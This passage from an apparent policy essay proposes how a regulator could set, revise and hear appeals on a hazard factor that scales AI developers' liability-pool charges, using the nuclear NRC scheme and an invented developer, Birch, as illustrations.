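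Given this evidence, a few broad bands would be safer than a finely graded factor. The regulator should move a developer between bands only when several kinds of evidence agree, and should require security controls and access for inspectors for the lower bands. This would blur real differences between developers, but would make it harder for them to save money by improving a single test score.

### Revisions and appeals

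The NRC adjusts the caps on deferred premiums every five years, which would be far too slow for AI. Gray Swan lists five new models from Google and OpenAI between 10 and 18 November 2026. If Birch released a much more dangerous model in February and the regulator did not review its factor until December, Birch would underpay for ten months.

Changing the formula constantly would also weaken the incentive, because a developer will not spend money on safety to earn a lower charge if it cannot predict how the formula will change. The regulator could fix the formula for a year, as Trout proposes for the survey, and update each developer's factor whenever the developer released a major model, gave an existing one new abilities or had a serious incident. A new model could start in the highest band until the regulator had enough evidence to move it, which would give developers a reason to cooperate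 with testing.

Unlike the NRC's increases in the primary layer, a hazard factor would involve a great deal of discretion, so the regulator should consult on its method, give written reasons for each rating and let developers challenge their ratings. The NRC's inflation notice contained an error even though it involved a much simpler calculation.

Appeals could make charges too low on average, because a developer will challenge a factor that is too high and accept one that is too low. Suppose four typical developers should each have a factor of 1, but the regulator rates two of them at 2 and two at 0.5. The first two appeal and win, and the others do not appeal. The average factor falls to 0.75, so the regulator collects a quarter less than it should.

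The other members of a pool could correct this if the law let them appeal too. In the invented example, Birch's low rating would cost each typical developer about $700 million after a disaster, so they would have a strong reason to object. Much of the evidence they would need about a competitor's models would be confidential, but an independent reviewer could examine it for them.

The same reviewer could handle disputes over private tests. A developer cannot easily contest a score without seeing the questions, but a developer that has seen them could train its next model to pass. Classified test results pose a similar problem, so the reviewer would need a security clearance.

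An appeal could take longer than the model stays in use. The regulator could set a deadline of a few weeks for deciding appeals and collect the disputed charge in the meantime, then refund any overpayment with interest if the developer won.
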